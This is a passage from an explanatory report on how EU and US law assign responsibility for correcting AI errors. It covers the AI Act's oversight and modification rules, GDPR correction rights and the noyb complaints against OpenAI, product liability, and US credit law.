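Under Article 14(3), the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool might build in a stop button and instruct employers to have a trained recruiter check every rejection, which the employers would have to pay for.

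In the text published by the European Commission, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The deployer does not have to find the cause of the problem, which it often would be unable to do.

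The provider is mainly responsible for repair. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists "necessary corrective actions" under Article 20 among the provider's duties. The provider must take these actions when a system does not comply with the Act, but may withdraw or disable the system instead of repairing it.

A system can comply with the Act and still make mistakes. Article 15 requires the provider to state how accurate the system is. If the provider states 98 per cent, the system can get 200 of 10,000 cases wrong and still meet that figure. A pattern of refusing returning parents might break the Act's rules on bias, but a single wrong refusal probably would not.

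### The dates after July 2026

The duties in Articles 14, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

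According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the recitals of its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 14 but several to Article 25.

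Article 111, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers systems already on the market. A high-risk system sold before the duties start is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have their own deadline. The exemption gives the owner of an old system a reason to avoid major repairs.

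### When a repair makes the deployer a provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The new provider must manage risks, write technical documentation and put the modified system through a new assessment. The original provider is no longer responsible for that version.

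If the lender retrains its network to stop it from refusing returning parents, the change may also affect accuracy for other groups and count as a substantial modification. The lender avoids that risk if it leaves the network alone and reverses those refusals by hand, so the rule can discourage the more lasting repair. But the rule has a good reason behind it. Retraining can introduce hundreds of new errors, and whoever changes the network should have to show that the new version works.

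It is often unclear which changes count. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that uses a tool to screen job applications. The retailer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the language model inside the tool. Schnurr finds all these cases ambiguous. He also suggests that regulators consider changes to filters, safety thresholds and human oversight, so even a new constraint layer could raise the question. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input for the series that included his paper, and businesses have an interest in flexible rules. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

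A provider can reduce the uncertainty by planning changes in advance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration approves similar change plans for medical devices.

Schnurr also points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. This rule works for a machine with a new guard rail, but in a neural network many decisions depend on the same weights, so it is hard to show that retraining left any aspect unaffected without testing it again.

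The July amendments give more help to a deployer that does become a provider. The original provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing and validation. The article does not mention handing over the weights. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

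Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under a threshold discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies such a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the developer trained the model on 9 trillion tokens, a hospital would have to fine-tune it on about 3 trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would use about 1/300,000 of that computing power. But the hospital could still become the provider of a high-risk system that contains the model. A company can become one without changing any weights, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants.

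### Contesting an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

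A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a four-second approval is unlikely to be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

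In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result. A lender can do this even with an unreadable network by rerunning an application with one entry changed.

Article 22 can therefore help an applicant even if nobody understands the network's weights, but it works one case at a time. If a network wrongly refuses 1,000 returning parents a year and 5 per cent of them successfully contest the decision, 950 wrong refusals remain. Article 22 does not oblige the lender to use the 50 successful challenges to retrain the network.

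### False statements about real people

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Article 5 requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct such data without delay. An employee can correct a wrong birthday by editing its entry in a customer database, but a language model has no such entry.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules with two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him. He was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

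OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Hit By Austrian Complaint Over ChatGPT ‘False Data’* reports the company's explanation that ChatGPT predicts the most likely next words and that factual accuracy is an "area of active research". heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI could only block certain prompts. Blocking Schrems's name would probably also suppress correct answers about him, much as Google Photos stopped finding real gorillas after Google blocked that label.

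In its privacy policy, OpenAI warned users that it might not be able to correct every inaccuracy and suggested they ask it to remove their personal information instead. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria CSO files privacy complaint over ChatGPT misinformation* reports noyb's objection that the GDPR provides for both correction and deletion, and that OpenAI cannot choose which right people may use.

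The model editing experiments described above partly support OpenAI. Editing methods can change a fact like a date of birth, so "impossible" is probably too strong, but current methods are too unreliable for a company that receives thousands of requests. The regulators still have to decide what counts as a reasonable step when an exact correction is unreliable.

The second complaint concerns a more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of this was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. According to the complaint, OpenAI had sent Holmen a template reply.

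By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer produced the story. noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). A web search adds correct text to the model's input without changing the weights, so the error could return if somebody used the same model without the search, though only OpenAI could test this thoroughly.

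Both complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the first complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending that December. The Holmen complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

Canada's privacy commissioners finished a similar investigation in May 2026. They found that ChatGPT users could not access, correct or delete personal details that OpenAI had bought or collected from the internet, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. OpenAI retired earlier models and now masks some personal information in its training data. It also agreed to explain more clearly how users can challenge an answer, and to test whether its models refuse to reveal the names and birthdays of public figures' children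 and other young relatives. These measures should reduce errors and privacy violations, but none lets users correct an individual fact in a model.

### Compensation for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

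If a company sells an insulin pump in 2027 and a 2028 update causes the pump's model to recommend dangerous doses, the maker cannot escape liability by showing that the pump was safe when sold. The directive covers defects caused by updates under the maker's control, as well as a failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker that can still send updates, as most developers of hosted models can, remains in control for this purpose.

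The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in an unreadable system. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. Unreadable weights alone should not be enough to establish it, since tests could have revealed the dangerous doses.

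Having to pay for injuries gives a developer good reason to repair the cause, but the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A parent who is refused a loan and a man falsely called a murderer would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

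### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people close to an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little control over. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

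One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light made an open valve appear closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing situation. In both cases, the system's design made the operators' mistakes more likely.

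The fatal Uber crash of 2018 both supports and complicates her argument. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American investigators criticised Uber's safety practices and found that its software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. But they concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Some overseers fail at a task they could have performed, and a rule that never held them responsible might make them less careful.

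The law can also address Elish's concern by placing responsibility on the employer or the maker rather than the overseer. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers authority and support, so an employer that gives them four seconds per case may be in breach. Under the product liability rules, an injured person can claim from the maker without proving that any employee was at fault.

Chiodo and colleagues doubt that better job descriptions will fully solve the problem. They argue that explaining a decision trades off against assigning responsibility for it. A person who can only accept or reject an output has too little influence to deserve much of the blame. Giving that person more influence makes them more responsible, but it also makes the joint result harder to predict and explain. They want the law to distinguish between these arrangements instead of treating every human in the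 process as the same safeguard.

### Credit decisions in the United States

American credit law relies more on requiring lenders to give reasons than on having people oversee decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to state the specific principal reasons or offer to provide them on request. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough, and the rule has no exception for models whose reasons are hard to determine. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute wrong information held by a credit bureau.

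| Question | US credit law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Does a refused applicant get reasons? | Yes, the specific principal ones | Yes, on request, for decisions covered by Article 22 |
| Can the applicant correct wrong data? | Yes; the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate | Yes; the company usually has one month to respond |
| Can the applicant demand human review? | Not under these two laws | Yes, in most cases covered by Article 22 |
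| Must the lender assign an overseer to a credit-scoring model? | Not under these two laws | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Does one wrong refusal oblige anyone to retrain the model? | No | No |

A returning parent in the United States might receive a letter that gives "length of employment" as a reason. She could see what had counted against her and correct the record if it was wrong. If the record is accurate but leads the network to a wrong prediction, she has nothing to correct, whereas an applicant in the EU can ask a person to reconsider the decision. But the American lender has to provide or offer reasons for every refusal, so a pattern may become visible even if few applicants complain. For a neural network, those reasons will usually come from software that approximates the model, and they may be wrong.

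### Four gaps between duties and repairs

Some errors may remain even if every party follows the law. One reason is that the company responsible for a system may be unable to correct it. For example, a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model is the tool's provider and is responsible for its accuracy, but it cannot change the model. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the model's supplier on information, technical access and other assistance, but sets no deadline for correcting errors. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but their use is voluntary.

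A company can also repair a system without proof that the repair worked. Holmen cannot tell whether the false story is still in the model, and American regulators are still examining whether Waymo's school-bus recall was adequate. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second was tested with the old ratings, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. The first system's provider can show that its update succeeded, but it is unclear who should test the two systems together.

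A stop has no owner when nobody is clearly responsible for using it. Schnurr considers a general-purpose agent connected to a company's internal systems. If the agent starts contributing to recruitment decisions on its own, no manager has chosen to use it for that purpose, so probably nobody has assigned an overseer or decided who may halt it. Perez found many incidents in which authority to halt the system was missing.

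Finally, nobody may read the logs. Deployers must keep them and monitor their systems, but Article 26 does not specify how many decisions anyone has to check. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by an adviser to small and medium-sized companies, reports that many of them treat Article 26 as the vendor's job and lack evidence of their own monitoring. The vendor cannot find errors in these companies' logs if it never sees them.

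### Better enforcement or a ban

One response is to enforce the existing duties before adding more. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can show that they fail. They will let authorities demand corrective action, and the new liability rules will make some errors expensive. Regulators can also act before a product reaches the public. The Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) describes the Irish regulator's work with companies on about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025. After one review, Meta filtered its training data and removed identifying details, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

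The noyb complaints are evidence against relying on enforcement alone. The GDPR has applied since 2018, yet Holmen has waited 20 months without a decision. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 per cent more than the year before, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. More staff would speed up decisions but would not give OpenAI a reliable way to correct an individual fact.

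The alternative is to forbid uses in which errors cannot be corrected. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argues that nobody should use a system to generate data about individuals unless it can produce accurate and transparent results, according to Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024).

The EU has already adopted a narrow ban of this kind. From 2 December 2026, providers may not sell systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable safeguards to prevent such outputs and correct misuse. The EU lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters as possible safeguards. The provider therefore has to control the output reliably, but does not have to find and change the weights that produce it.

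A ban is easier to defend if it covers only uses in which a wrong output can cause serious harm before anyone can reverse it, and in which the provider cannot show that its indirect safeguards work. Such a ban would forbid a model from sending pneumonia patients home without a doctor's review, but it would let a lender use a neural network if refused applicants had a quick and effective appeal. A ban on every system whose errors nobody can correct directly would exclude nearly all neural networks, including some that make fewer mistakes than the people or readable models that would replace them. It would also hold networks to a standard that doctors do not meet, since nobody can directly edit a doctor's judgment.

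In his 2022 work on government algorithms, Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make flawed algorithms seem legitimate and protect vendors and agencies from accountability. He proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively. A hospital or lender could meet a similar requirement by giving its reviewers test cases like those described above before the system makes decisions about real people.
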